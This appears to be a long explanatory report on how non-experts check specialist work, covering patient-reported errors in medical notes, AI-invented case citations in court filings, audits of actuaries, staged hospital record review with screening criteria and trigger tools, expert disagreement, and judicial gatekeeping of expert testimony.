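The program can also miss errors when converting a PDF to text garbles the numbers, or when a paper doesn't report enough of them. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) has a separate category, "incomplete", for *p*-values that appear without the figures needed to check them. Errors are therefore harder to catch when authors report less, which is a good reason for journals to require full reporting.

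### Facts that only the patient knows

Patients who read their own medical notes may not understand the diagnosis, but unlike most other non-expert reviewers, they know which shoulder hurts, what they told the doctor and which pills they actually take. A patient in *What Patients Value About Reading Visit Notes* liked to see that the notes were consistent with the conversation in the consulting room. A clerk could not make this check because it relies on the patient's memory.

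*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 136,815 American patients who could read their outpatient notes, of whom 29,656 (22%) replied. One in five of those who had read a note said they had found a mistake, and 40% of these thought it was serious. The mistakes that patients called very serious mostly concerned diagnoses, medical history, medication, physical examinations and test results, but some notes described the wrong patient or the wrong side of the body. Because most patients didn't reply, those who had found a mistake may be overrepresented.

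Later surveys found both lower and higher rates. In *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 79 of 445 British patients (18%) had noticed errors in their records. Several described appointments that didn't match what they had heard by letter or phone, and one couldn't tell whether an appointment was real because no letter had come. In a Swedish survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, half of 3,131 mental health patients said they had found an error, and about a third said they had found an omission. About four in ten of those who found either did nothing about it, as did a similar share of the other patients surveyed.

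None of these percentages measures sensitivity, because nobody knew how many errors the records contained. A patient who reported no errors may have had an accurate note or may have missed several mistakes. *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, in which 26 of 210 patients reported errors, acknowledges this problem and also warns that some reports may be disagreements with the doctor. Patients who have never had diabetes are in a good position to object to a note that says they have it, but if a doctor diagnoses anxiety and the patient is sure the problem is physical, either of them could be right.

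Patients may also find it hard to tell whether a mistake matters. A patient could notice that a note gives the wrong month for the start of a pain without knowing whether the date would change the treatment. Even people who study such mistakes don't always agree on how serious they are. *One note in three* (2026) is a census of errors in notes written by AI scribes, programs that draft a clinical note from the conversation between doctor and patient. The paper's author and an independent clinician rated the severity of errors that had already been graded under a written scheme. Across two rounds, their ratings matched the existing grades in 25 of 32 cases. The other seven differed by one level, with the author rating four errors as more severe and the clinician rating three as less severe.

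### Citations to cases that don't exist

A lawyer who cites an earlier decision implies that the decision exists, that any quotation from it is accurate, and that it supports the argument. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether the decision exists and whether the quotation matches its text. Judging whether it supports the argument often takes a lawyer.

AI chatbots have made the simplest of these checks much more necessary. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, describes an early and notorious example, the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*. Lawyers suing an airline cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side challenged the decisions, the lawyers handed in copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Checking a citation only works if the reviewer gets the source from somewhere other than the person or program that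 supplied the citation.

Charlotin's database had about 712 court decisions on AI-invented material at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a software vendor. With some exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the number of affected filings is probably higher. In England and Wales, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to a *Guardian* report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that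 didn't exist.

Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors. Invented citations accounted for 53% and false quotations for 20%, so a layperson with the right database could have found almost three quarters of the errors. Another 26% misrepresented real cases. The true share of misrepresentations is probably higher, because only errors that someone notices are counted, and a misrepresented case is harder to notice than an invented one.

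A partial check can miss the error that is harder to find, as in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026. *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that the defendants pointed out invented quotations and misstatements of the law in a brief. The lawyer who had signed it blamed a paralegal's oversight in checking the citations and filed a corrected version. This version removed the quotation marks around the invented quotations but still described the cases wrongly, so a paralegal who checked it only for false quotations would have found none.

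AI checks have not been a reliable substitute for opening the source. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a lawyer put a brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited did not exist, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

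A layperson who opens a cited source can sometimes see that it doesn't support the argument. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B) of the appellate rules in a notice reminding lawyers of their duties. That rule covers bankruptcy appeals. The court had meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on the discipline of lawyers. Anyone who read the cited rule could have seen the mistake. The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026) uses this example to show why people should read what they cite. But the article notes that lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a decision supports an argument. A layperson may also mistake a judge's passing remark for the ruling, or miss a difference in the facts that makes the decision irrelevant.

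New court rules differ on whether to require this last check. Another federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, has adopted a rule that takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026), anyone who signs a filing will certify that a human has independently verified that the authorities exist, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that each authority supports the point made. The court first proposed this only for documents prepared with generative AI, but the final rule covers all filings. A draft rule from the Supreme Court of Texas is narrower. It prohibits fabricated citations, quotations and holdings but doesn't require that an authority support the argument. The Tenth Circuit's rule covers this more difficult error, but people without a lawyer, whom the original proposal explicitly covered, may not have the training to certify that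 a case supports a legal point, even though they can confirm that it exists. LawDistrict found that 60% of the American cases it examined involved self-represented litigants.

Penalties vary. The Delaware judge sanctioned the partner in *Leiske* but not his firm. The judge in *Flycatcher* entered judgment against the lawyer's client after repeated false citations, and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in costs. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) explains that in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a Brooklyn judge found that a lawyer had broken the rules by citing an invented case but imposed no sanction. Judges have made the same mistake. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit took a Mississippi case away from a judge whose order, drafted with AI, contained an invented decision, made-up extracts from a statute and statements from people who didn't exist. Dechert's *AI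 Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the judge called the errors "clerical".

### How auditors check actuaries and valuers

Financial auditors have detailed rules for reviewing work they could not have done themselves. For example, a company that promises pensions to its employees has to state the cost in its accounts. An actuary estimates this cost from the employees' ages, salaries and life expectancies, and a discount rate that converts future payments into today's money. The auditor, who is an accountant, must decide whether to rely on the estimate.

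An auditor who hires a specialist, such as an actuary, begins by assessing the specialist. Under *AS 1210*, a standard from the PCAOB, the American regulator of public-company audits, the auditor should look at the specialist's licence or accreditation, experience in that kind of work, and reputation, and should not use the work of someone who lacks the necessary skill. The auditor should also check whether the specialist has financial, employment or family ties to the company. If such ties affect the specialist's objectivity, the auditor must examine the data, assumptions and methods more closely or hire someone else. Goldman's novice looks at credentials and interests too, but an auditor can also require the specialist to complete a questionnaire and can read the specialist's contract.

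The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB)'s *International Standard on Auditing 620* requires auditors to evaluate an expert's work by checking whether the conclusions are reasonable and consistent with other evidence, whether important assumptions and methods are reasonable, and whether important source data are relevant, complete and accurate. It also applies to experts working for the auditor. The IAASB (2026) has amended the standard for audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, to fit new ethical requirements on checking outside experts' competence and objectivity.

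An accountant can check much of a company's pension valuation without actuarial training. They can compare the list of employees that the actuary received with the company's personnel records, and can recalculate a discounted payment. A payment of £1 million due in 20 years is worth about £377,000 today at a discount rate of 5% and about £456,000, or a fifth more, at 4%. The calculation doesn't show which rate is right, but the accountant can ask whether the rate is in line with market interest rates and with the assumptions elsewhere in the accounts. An unusual assumption about how long the pensioners will live may be harder to judge.

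When a company's own specialist made the estimate, the auditor must test the data the company supplied and evaluate the assumptions and methods, but need not redo the work or check that it meets every technical standard of the specialist's field, according to PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025). In it, the regulator's inspection staff list failures they have seen. Some auditors filed the specialist's report without evaluating it. Others overlooked information in the company's annual filings that contradicted the report. Some tested the financial data but not the employee records behind a pension estimate or the geological data behind an estimate of oil reserves. Others lacked the skill to do the work themselves but did not bring in a specialist.

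The inspectors' list only gives examples, so it doesn't show how common each failure is. But several of these auditors missed things that an accountant could have checked, such as whether an employee's date of birth matched in two files. That comparison takes time and access but no actuarial knowledge. Better instructions or more time might fix that kind of failure. They would help less with an auditor who made every comparison and still couldn't tell that the actuary had chosen a poor model.

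### When every check comes back clean

Passing these checks is still some evidence that an assessment is sound, because someone who gets the dates, sums and quotations right was probably paying attention and may have been careful about the difficult parts too. Of the assessments that the reviewer in the first section accepted, 94.5% were right, compared with 90% before review. But if the remaining faults are all errors of judgement, a second reviewer who runs the same checks will not find them. Correct details are also weaker evidence about the difficult parts when the author is an AI system, which can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer.

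Suppose a doctor sees a 72-year-old woman with a new headache and diagnoses a tension headache. The doctor's letter has the right name and date of birth, a full history, a correct dose of painkiller and an accurate quotation from a guideline on tension headaches. It also records that her jaw aches when she chews. A specialist would ask why nobody had ordered urgent blood tests, because a new headache and an aching jaw at her age suggest giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness without prompt treatment. A clerk could confirm that the letter is complete, and the patient could confirm that it describes her symptoms exactly, but neither check would reveal that the diagnosis may be wrong.

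## How well does staged review with escalation work?

In staged review, a non-expert screens every file for signs of trouble, and an expert reads only the files that the non-expert flags. Suppose a doctor mistakes giant cell arteritis for a tension headache, and the patient comes back to hospital a week later, blind in one eye. A clerk can't spot the misdiagnosis, but can see that the readmission was unplanned and pass the file to a doctor, who works out what went wrong.

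### The Harvard procedure

Harvard researchers developed the best-known version of staged review to find out how often hospital care injures patients. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) describes its use on records from 51 New York hospitals. The researchers looked for *adverse events*, which are injuries that came from medical care rather than the patient's disease and that prolonged the stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. They also wanted to know how many resulted from negligence, which they defined as care below the standard that the local medical community expects.

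Trained nurses and medical-records analysts first checked each record against 18 explicit criteria. Most described events that a careful reader can recognise without judging the treatment, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre, an unplanned transfer to intensive care, an infection acquired in hospital, an unexpected death, or a letter suggesting a possible lawsuit. One covered any other bad outcome. Records that met at least one criterion went on to the next stage.

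Two physicians then read each record independently. Each rated their confidence that medical care had caused an injury, on a scale up to six, and then judged whether there was negligence. They could ask specialists for advice. A records supervisor checked for disagreements about adverse events and passed them to a senior physician, who reviewed the record independently. The researchers counted an adverse event when the physicians' average confidence was at least four.

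The screeners never had to decide whether a doctor had made a mistake. For example, a bad reaction to a drug meets a screening criterion whether the patient was taking the drug for the first time or had a known allergy to it. The physicians would call the reaction an adverse event in both cases, but would find negligence only if the allergy was known.

The screeners reviewed 30,195 records and flagged 7,817, about a quarter. Physicians read 7,743 of these and found 1,278 adverse events, 306 of them caused by negligence. They read about six flagged records for each adverse event and about 25 for each one caused by negligence.

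### What the screeners missed

Brennan and colleagues estimated the screeners' sensitivity at 89%. A supervisor screened 1% of the records again on a blank form, and the researchers treated the supervisor's answers as correct. This measures how well the screeners applied the criteria, but not how many injuries met none of the criteria, because the supervisor would have missed those too. An earlier test on 360 records from two teaching hospitals, published in 1989, found a sensitivity of about 84%.

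Australian researchers made a stricter check by also having a physician read some of the files that nurses had passed. The nurses screened 14,179 admissions from 1992 against 18 similar criteria and flagged 6,200 (44%), and physicians confirmed an adverse event in 2,353 of those. Of the 413 unflagged files that the physician read, three contained an adverse event, so the negative predictive value (the share of unflagged files with no adverse event) was 99.3% in this sample. If the other unflagged files were similar, the nurses missed about 58 adverse events in total, which gives a sensitivity of 97.6% and a false-alarm rate of 33%.

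The sensitivity is reported to a decimal place but is less precise than that, because it depends on three files from the first two hospitals in the study. The nurses had at least five years' clinical experience and two weeks of special training. They were non-experts only in the sense that they could not reliably have judged what had caused an injury, as the physicians did. An office clerk using the same list might do much worse.

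*Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) averages published results and reports a sensitivity of 84.5% for the Harvard criteria, which fits the earlier studies, but a specificity of only 11.5%. At that specificity, screeners would flag almost nine in ten files with no adverse event, whereas the New York screeners flagged only a quarter of all files. The 11.5% comes from a single Spanish study, which found adverse events in 11.9% of patients. But the study's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values are consistent with one another only if about 42% of the files contained an adverse event. The most likely explanation is that these figures come from a selected group of files, so the 11.5% is probably a poor guide to how the criteria perform on ordinary ones.

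### Counting the expert's time

Suppose an institution has 1,000 files, 50 of them faulty. A screener flags 84% of the faulty files, as in the 1989 test, and 40% of the sound ones. An expert then reads every flagged file and recognises 80% of the faulty ones. The expert reads 422 files, 42 of them faulty, and catches about 34. The screener misses eight faulty files, and the expert misses about eight more.

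| Arrangement | Files the expert reads | Faults caught | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every assessment | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Screen, then escalate | 422 | 34 | 16 |
| Send everything to the expert | 1,000 | 40 | 10 |

If a screener with this many false alarms overrode assessments themselves, accuracy would fall from 95% to about 61%, even if they corrected all 42 of the faulty files they flagged, because they would also spoil 380 sound ones. With escalation, the expert reads the 380 sound files and leaves them alone, so accuracy rises to about 98%. At ten minutes a file, reading those sound files takes the expert 63 hours.

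The whole procedure catches a share of faults equal to the screener's sensitivity multiplied by the expert's, which here is 0.84 × 0.8, or about 67%. A perfect expert would catch 42 faults instead of 34, but not the eight that the screener passed. The same limit applies when a junior lawyer or an AI system decides which documents a senior lawyer sees, so it is usually sensible to set the first stage to flag too much.

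If the expert also read the remaining 578 files, they would catch about six more faults and need some 90 readings for each, compared with fewer than 13 for each fault among the flagged files. The estimate of six is probably too high, because faults that the screener couldn't see may also be harder for the expert to see.

The example so far assumes that the expert never objects to a sound assessment. If the expert instead wrongly changes 5% of the sound assessments they read, staged review corrects 34 faulty assessments and spoils 19 sound ones. An expert who read everything would correct 40 and spoil 47 or 48, which is worse than accepting every assessment unread. Staged review does better because the screener removes most of the sound assessments, raising the share of faulty ones from 5% to 10%. At that share, the expert corrects more assessments than they spoil. When faults are rare and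 experts make mistakes, staged review can therefore be both more accurate and cheaper than sending everything to an expert.

### Broad criteria and narrow triggers

The Harvard method takes a lot of staff time. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit, developed the Global Trigger Tool as a quicker alternative for hospitals that want to track harm over time. It has 54 "triggers", most narrower than the Harvard criteria. They include a blood transfusion, a sharp drop in haemoglobin, and a dose of naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids. Two reviewers each spend up to 20 minutes looking for triggers in the relevant parts of the record and then agree on their findings. A physician approves the findings, generally without reading the record, so the second stage is a weaker check than in the Harvard method. The original tool also leaves out harm from failures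 to act.

Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues (2013), in *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, tried both methods on the same 350 admissions to a Swedish orthopaedic department. Each method had its own team of one nurse and two physicians. For a fairer comparison, both teams used the same definition of an adverse event, which included failures to act, and both had their physicians review the forwarded records. The nurses forwarded a file only if they thought a match might mean harm to the patient.

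The nurse with the Harvard criteria forwarded 111 files, in which her team's physicians found 151 adverse events. The nurse with the triggers forwarded 132 files, but her team's physicians found only 99. Each team's physicians then reviewed the events that only the other team had found, and the totals rose to 155 and 137, out of 160 that at least one team had recognised. The second team had therefore overlooked many events that it accepted once shown them. Most of these were fairly mild, such as pressure sores, leaking drips and patients who could not empty their bladders.

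The Harvard method was also faster for the nurses, with a median of three minutes a file against eight. Reading straight through a short record may take less time than searching it for 53 triggers, the number in the Swedish version. But the nurse on the Harvard team already knew orthopaedics and the hospital's computer system, while the other team came from other specialties. With only one team for each method, the study can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the people using it. Experience seems to matter, since Sharek, Parry and colleagues (2011), in *Performance Characteristics of a Methodology to Quantify Adverse Events over Time*, found that an experienced team using the Global Trigger Tool identified substantially more adverse events than newly trained teams.

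Some triggers rarely pointed to an adverse event. The Swedish reviewers noted 74 doses of anti-sickness medicine, of which one was connected with an adverse event, compared with 25 of 33 pressure sores. An institution can use figures like these to drop triggers that waste time, though a trigger that rarely finds a problem may still be worth keeping if it is the only one that detects a serious fault.

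In a second Swedish study, *Validation of triggers and development of a pediatric trigger tool* (Unbeck, Lindemalm and colleagues, 2014), nurses checked 600 children's records for 88 triggers. They found at least one trigger in 417 records, decided that 121 of these contained only false alarms, and forwarded the other 296 to physicians. The physicians confirmed at least one adverse event in 204 of those, a much better yield than in New York. They also found 24 adverse events that the nurses had missed, all in records forwarded for other reasons. The physicians did not review the remaining 304 records, so nobody knows how many adverse events those contained.

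Two nurses separately read every tenth record and disagreed in 15 of 60 cases about whether a physician should see the record. The physician found no adverse event in eight of the 15 and one minor event in each of the other seven. Without the second reading, whether a physician saw those seven would have depended on which nurse read the record.

The nurses averaged about 24 minutes a record and the physicians about 18, for a total of roughly 239 hours of nursing time and 88 hours of physician time. Physicians reading all 600 records at the same speed would have needed 178 hours. The nurses therefore spent 239 hours to save the physicians about 90, which is worthwhile only if physicians are very scarce or very expensive. Routine use should take less time, because the nurses were new to the method and the researchers later cut the list to 29 triggers. But any estimate of the savings from staged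 review should include the time spent on the first stage.

Sicily has used the Global Trigger Tool routinely in 44 public hospitals. The abstract of *Assessing the development and implementation of the Global Trigger Tool method* reports that, of 14,706 records, 37.9% had at least one trigger and 6.6% had at least one adverse event. Nearly six records had a trigger for each one that had an adverse event, about the same ratio as in New York. Hospitals that rely on staff to report incidents avoid the work of reviewing records but find far fewer adverse events. A 2016 review cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* concluded that voluntary reports pick up about 4% of the adverse events that a trigger-based search finds.

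### When the experts disagree

In all these results, the physicians' verdict is the reference standard. Brennan and colleagues tested how stable that verdict was by having a second team review 318 flagged records again. In 89% of the records, the two teams agreed about whether there had been an adverse event, but most of these were records in which neither team found one. Both teams found an adverse event in 35 records, and only one team did in another 34.

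For negligence, the teams agreed on 93% of the records, but they disagreed even more often about the records in which at least one of them found it. Both teams found negligence in four of these records, and only one team did in 21. Two teams that each find negligence in 4 or 5% of records will agree on about 91% of all records by chance. Researchers therefore often report *kappa*, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with zero for chance agreement and one for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.61 for adverse events and 0.24 for negligence.

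If one team's judgements are treated as correct, the other team found 63% or 73% of the adverse events, depending on which team is the standard. Real experts may therefore recognise fewer faults than the 80% assumed in the example above. The same calculation gives 25% or 31% for negligence, the question closest to whether a doctor's judgement was faulty. Brennan and colleagues note that only two teams took part in this test and that kappa rose to 0.49 when they counted any evidence of negligence. They also accept that physicians find it difficult to judge whether care has met the expected standard.

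Australian physicians did about as well on adverse events, with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.55, but their kappa for preventability was 0.33. When two physicians disagreed about whether an adverse event had occurred, they discussed the file with a third. Of the 2,353 adverse events the study counted, 906 (39%) came from such disagreements. In a later study of 500 records from Utah and Colorado, kappa was about 0.4 for adverse events and 0.2 for negligent ones. A Dutch hospital study, *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, also reports that reviewers detect adverse events consistently but don't agree about which were preventable.

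Some of this variation comes from the rules of the review. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* examined eight two-stage studies, six of which used a six-point scale for whether medical care had caused the injury. Four of the six required a score of at least four to count the injury, while the other two required only a two. A file correctly flagged under the looser rule could therefore be a false alarm under the stricter one. *The Global Trigger Tool*, a New Zealand review of the evidence, concludes that the accuracy of a screening tool can't be established reliably without a firm standard to compare it against.

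Screeners and experts may also disagree about what is worth flagging. *Health Care Quality*, a summary of US government-funded research, describes a study in which nurses and physicians reviewed the same records. They agreed about the quality of care only slightly more often than would be expected by chance. When physicians disagreed with a nurse, they usually thought that the problem was unavoidable, was a small lapse in otherwise satisfactory care, existed before admission or did no harm. In some of these cases, the nurse may have noticed a real lapse that the physician thought unimportant. A study that scores nurses against physicians would count this as a false alarm.

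*Reliability of medical audit in quality assessment of medical care* found kappa values between 0.2 and 0.6 among physicians reviewing heart patients, and recommends using more than one expert. But this uses up much of the time that screening saves. In the earlier example, two experts reading 422 files make 844 readings. If they need a third opinion on about a third of the files, as the Australian physicians did, the total rises to about 980, almost as many as the 1,000 readings needed for one expert to read every file. An institution could save some of that time by asking for a second expert only when the first is unsure or the consequences are serious.

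### Reading the files that nobody flagged

Experts can estimate how much the first stage misses by reading a random sample of the files it passed. Suppose they read 300 and find no faults. If 1% of all the passed files were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The experts can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the passed files are faulty. For any sample with no faults, the 95% upper limit on the faulty share is roughly three divided by the number of files in the sample.

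In the Swedish orthopaedic study, a physician on the Harvard team checked every tenth unflagged record, about 24 in all, and found no adverse events. Because the sample was so small, up to 12% of the unflagged records could still have contained one. The other team's separate review of all 350 admissions was a far better test.

Even a low limit on the fault rate may leave room for many missed faults. Suppose an institution has found 100 faults by staged review and has 6,000 unflagged files. If experts find no faults in a sample of 300 unflagged files, the limit is 1%, so up to 60 of the 6,000 could still be faulty. Staged review might then have missed more than a third of all faults. This calculation assumes that the experts recognise every fault they read. If they recognise only 80%, the limit rises to 1.25%.

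American law requires this kind of check in cervical screening. Cytotechnologists, who are trained to examine cells but are not physicians, look at each slide under a microscope and send any with suspicious cells to a pathologist for diagnosis. The laboratory can report slides that look normal without a pathologist seeing them. But rules based on the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 require it to first rescreen at least 10% of the cases that its technologists call negative, including some from women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. A pathologist, a supervisor or an experienced technologist can do the rescreening.

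Rescreening a sample of negative slides is better for monitoring technologists than for protecting individual women. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 negative slides, of which 100 contain abnormal cells that the technologist missed. A random 10% sample would include about ten of these. If the second reader recognises 80% of them, about eight women get a corrected result and the other 92 still get a false all-clear. Rescreening every slide would correct 80 results but would take 10,000 second readings rather than 1,000. Choosing slides from high-risk women catches more mistakes for the same effort, but the laboratory then has to count those slides separately because their error rate may differ from that of the other slides.

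Rescreening can't catch some mistakes. If the doctor's sample missed the abnormal cells, every reader will correctly call the slide normal. American laboratories must also recheck a woman's negative slides from the previous five years when they find a serious abnormality. This can reveal an old mistake, but too late to prevent the delay in her treatment. The reader also knows about the later finding, which makes faint signs easier to see than they were at the time.

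### Faults that meet no criterion

Most of the Harvard criteria describe something bad that has happened to the patient. If a doctor prescribes a drug despite a known allergy and the patient has no reaction, the screener may have nothing to find. Brennan and colleagues say that they did not try to measure negligence that caused no injury, and that medical records are probably a poor source of information about it. Thomas and Petersen (2003), in *Measuring Errors and Adverse Events in Health Care*, distinguish individual errors from latent ones, which are weaknesses in the system. A hospital that stores two similar-looking drugs side by side has a latent error even if nobody has picked up the wrong one, and no patient's file would mention it.

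Incomplete records can hide injuries too. In the Australian study, physicians found adverse events in 18.4% of admissions with complete records, but in only 11.5% of those with four parts of the record missing. The researchers thought reviewers were less likely to detect injuries when documentation was incomplete. A hospital with poor records that looked only at its number of adverse events could therefore think its care was safer than it was.

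Experts can add criteria for faults they know the list misses. Swedish researchers put difficulty emptying the bladder on their list for children, although no other record-review tool included it. The nurses found it ten times, and the physicians judged it an adverse event each time. Catch-all criteria and samples of unflagged files can also help identify such gaps, if someone studies what turns up in them.

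A missed diagnosis is harder to catch in time. In one case from the New York study, a physician examined only part of the bowel of a middle-aged man with rectal bleeding, found nothing and reassured him, although the bleeding continued. The man went into hospital 22 months later with colon cancer that had spread to his liver. A screener could notice the hospital admission and the cancer, but by then it was probably too late to cure him. To catch the fault earlier, the screener would have needed a criterion about what the physician did, such as whether a full examination followed when bleeding continued after a partial one.

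## How do courts and benefit offices check specialist evidence?

An American trial judge who doubts an expert witness usually has to decide without specialist help whether the jury should hear the testimony, whereas a hospital clerk who sees signs of trouble in a file can pass it to a doctor. Judges may appoint their own experts but rarely do. If the judge admits the testimony, jurors assess it next, and they probably know no more about the science than the judge does.

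### The judge as gatekeeper

For much of the twentieth century, American courts used a test from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision about an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, a court admits scientific evidence only if experts in the field generally accept the method behind it. Some state courts still use this test, but the Supreme Court replaced it for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). In that case, two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused such defects. The families' eight experts used animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and reanalyses of the published data to reach the opposite conclusion.

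The US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for deciding whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid. It suggested asking whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether it has passed peer review, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether there are standards for using it, and whether the field accepts it. No single answer settles the matter. In 1999, the Court extended the judge's duty to cover testimony from engineers and other experts who aren't scientists.

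Chief Justice Rehnquist doubted that judges could do this. He wrote that he didn't know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability", and suspected that some federal judges wouldn't know either. When the Bendectin case returned to the appeals court, Judge Alex Kozinski admitted that he and his colleagues were largely untrained in science and no match for the witnesses. They still excluded the families' experts, partly because the experts had formed their opinions for the lawsuit rather than in independent research. A judge can check this without knowing any pharmacology, and it is evidence about the experts' interests, one of Goldman's five sources of evidence about experts.

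Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the party presenting an expert to show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The judge doesn't have to decide that the opinion is correct, so two experts who contradict each other can both meet these requirements.

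The phrase "more likely than not" was added to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 in December 2023. It was already the standard, but many courts had left juries to weigh problems such as thin data or a misapplied method. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the reporter of the committee that drafted the change, quotes the committee's explanation that judges should be stricter because jurors may lack the specialist knowledge to evaluate an expert's methods or to notice when a conclusion goes further than the methods allow. Most judges lack that knowledge too, but they have written arguments from both sides and can question the expert before the trial.

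A judge doesn't have to decide whether expert evidence is reliable if nobody objects to it. The check therefore depends on the other side's lawyer noticing a problem, and a defendant who can't afford an expert may never learn about the problem.

The committee also wanted to stop forensic experts from claiming more certainty than their methods justify. The reporter had found such overstatement in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases, and he drafted an explicit ban. The Justice Department opposed it and pointed to its own guidelines, which allow an examiner to testify to a "source identification". The reporter heard explanations at four meetings of how this differed from a "match", but after 40 years of working on evidence law he still couldn't see the difference, and he doubted that a juror could. The committee settled for a smaller change to the rule and a note advising experts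 to avoid claims of absolute certainty when their method is subjective.

### Do judges understand the questions?

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges. Most supported the role of judges as gatekeepers of scientific evidence, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and 4% of error rates. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. "Bendectin causes birth defects" is falsifiable because researchers can compare the children of women who took it with those of women who didn't.

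To work out how likely a fingerprint match is to be right, a judge has to know how the police found the suspect as well as how often the method fails. Suppose a method wrongly declares a match in 1% of comparisons between different people's prints. If the police compare a print from a crime scene with 10,000 people who didn't leave it, they should expect about 100 false matches, so the 1% error rate doesn't mean that a match is 99% certain to be right.

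The survey is 25 years old, and a judge who struggles to define a term in an interview might do better when lawyers for both sides explain it. Judges may also consider error without using the word. *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014) notes that earlier research found judges used error rates less than the other *Daubert* factors, and examines whether they assess the risk of error in other ways.

In an experiment published in 2000, Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff asked Florida judges to decide, as they might in court, whether to admit an expert's testimony about a psychological study in a sexual harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study. Others read about one that lacked a control group, contained a *confound* (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or used an experimenter who knew which result to expect. The researchers also varied whether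 the study had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Most of the judges would have excluded the testimony, but neither the flaws nor the publication reliably affected their decisions.

The number of exclusions can be a misleading measure of success, because judges who exclude sound and flawed studies at the same rate reduce the amount of expert testimony that juries hear without improving it. Raloff, in *Science News*, reports a study in which challenges to expert evidence in federal civil cases rose from about 20 a year in the early 1980s to nearly 150 a year in the late 1990s, while the number of cases grew by only 30%. In surveys, the share of federal judges who said they had admitted all the expert evidence in their most recent civil trial fell from 75% in 1991 to 59% in 1998. Judges had become stricter, but these figures don't show whether they were excluding the right experts.

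### What jurors notice

In a 2009 paper, Kovera, McAuliff and Narina Nunez tested the same kinds of flaw on 248 adults eligible for jury service. The participants read about a child sexual abuse trial in which a defence expert described his study of witnesses' memory and suggestibility. They rated the sound version of the study above the version with no control group, but not above the versions with a confound or a biased experimenter. A missing control group is perhaps the easiest of these flaws to see, because a reader only has to ask what the results are compared with. But the quality of the study didn't affect how credible participants found the child or how well they thought the police had conducted the interview.

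The Supreme Court expected cross-examination and opposing witnesses to expose weak but admissible evidence. In 2008, Levett and Kovera tested whether opposing witnesses do this by varying the quality of a defence expert's research and adding an opposing expert for some mock jurors. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of the defence expert whether the research was good or bad, even when the opposing expert explained what was wrong with the method. In an audit, the same pattern would lead reviewers to flag more flawed assessments but also more sound ones.

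Cross-examination can do better if the lawyer knows what to ask. Austin and Kovera reported in 2015 that questions about a missing control group helped mock jurors recognise the problem. But the lawyer must find the flaw first, and will probably need an expert's help if it is less obvious. Jurors then have to understand the flaw but don't have to find it themselves.

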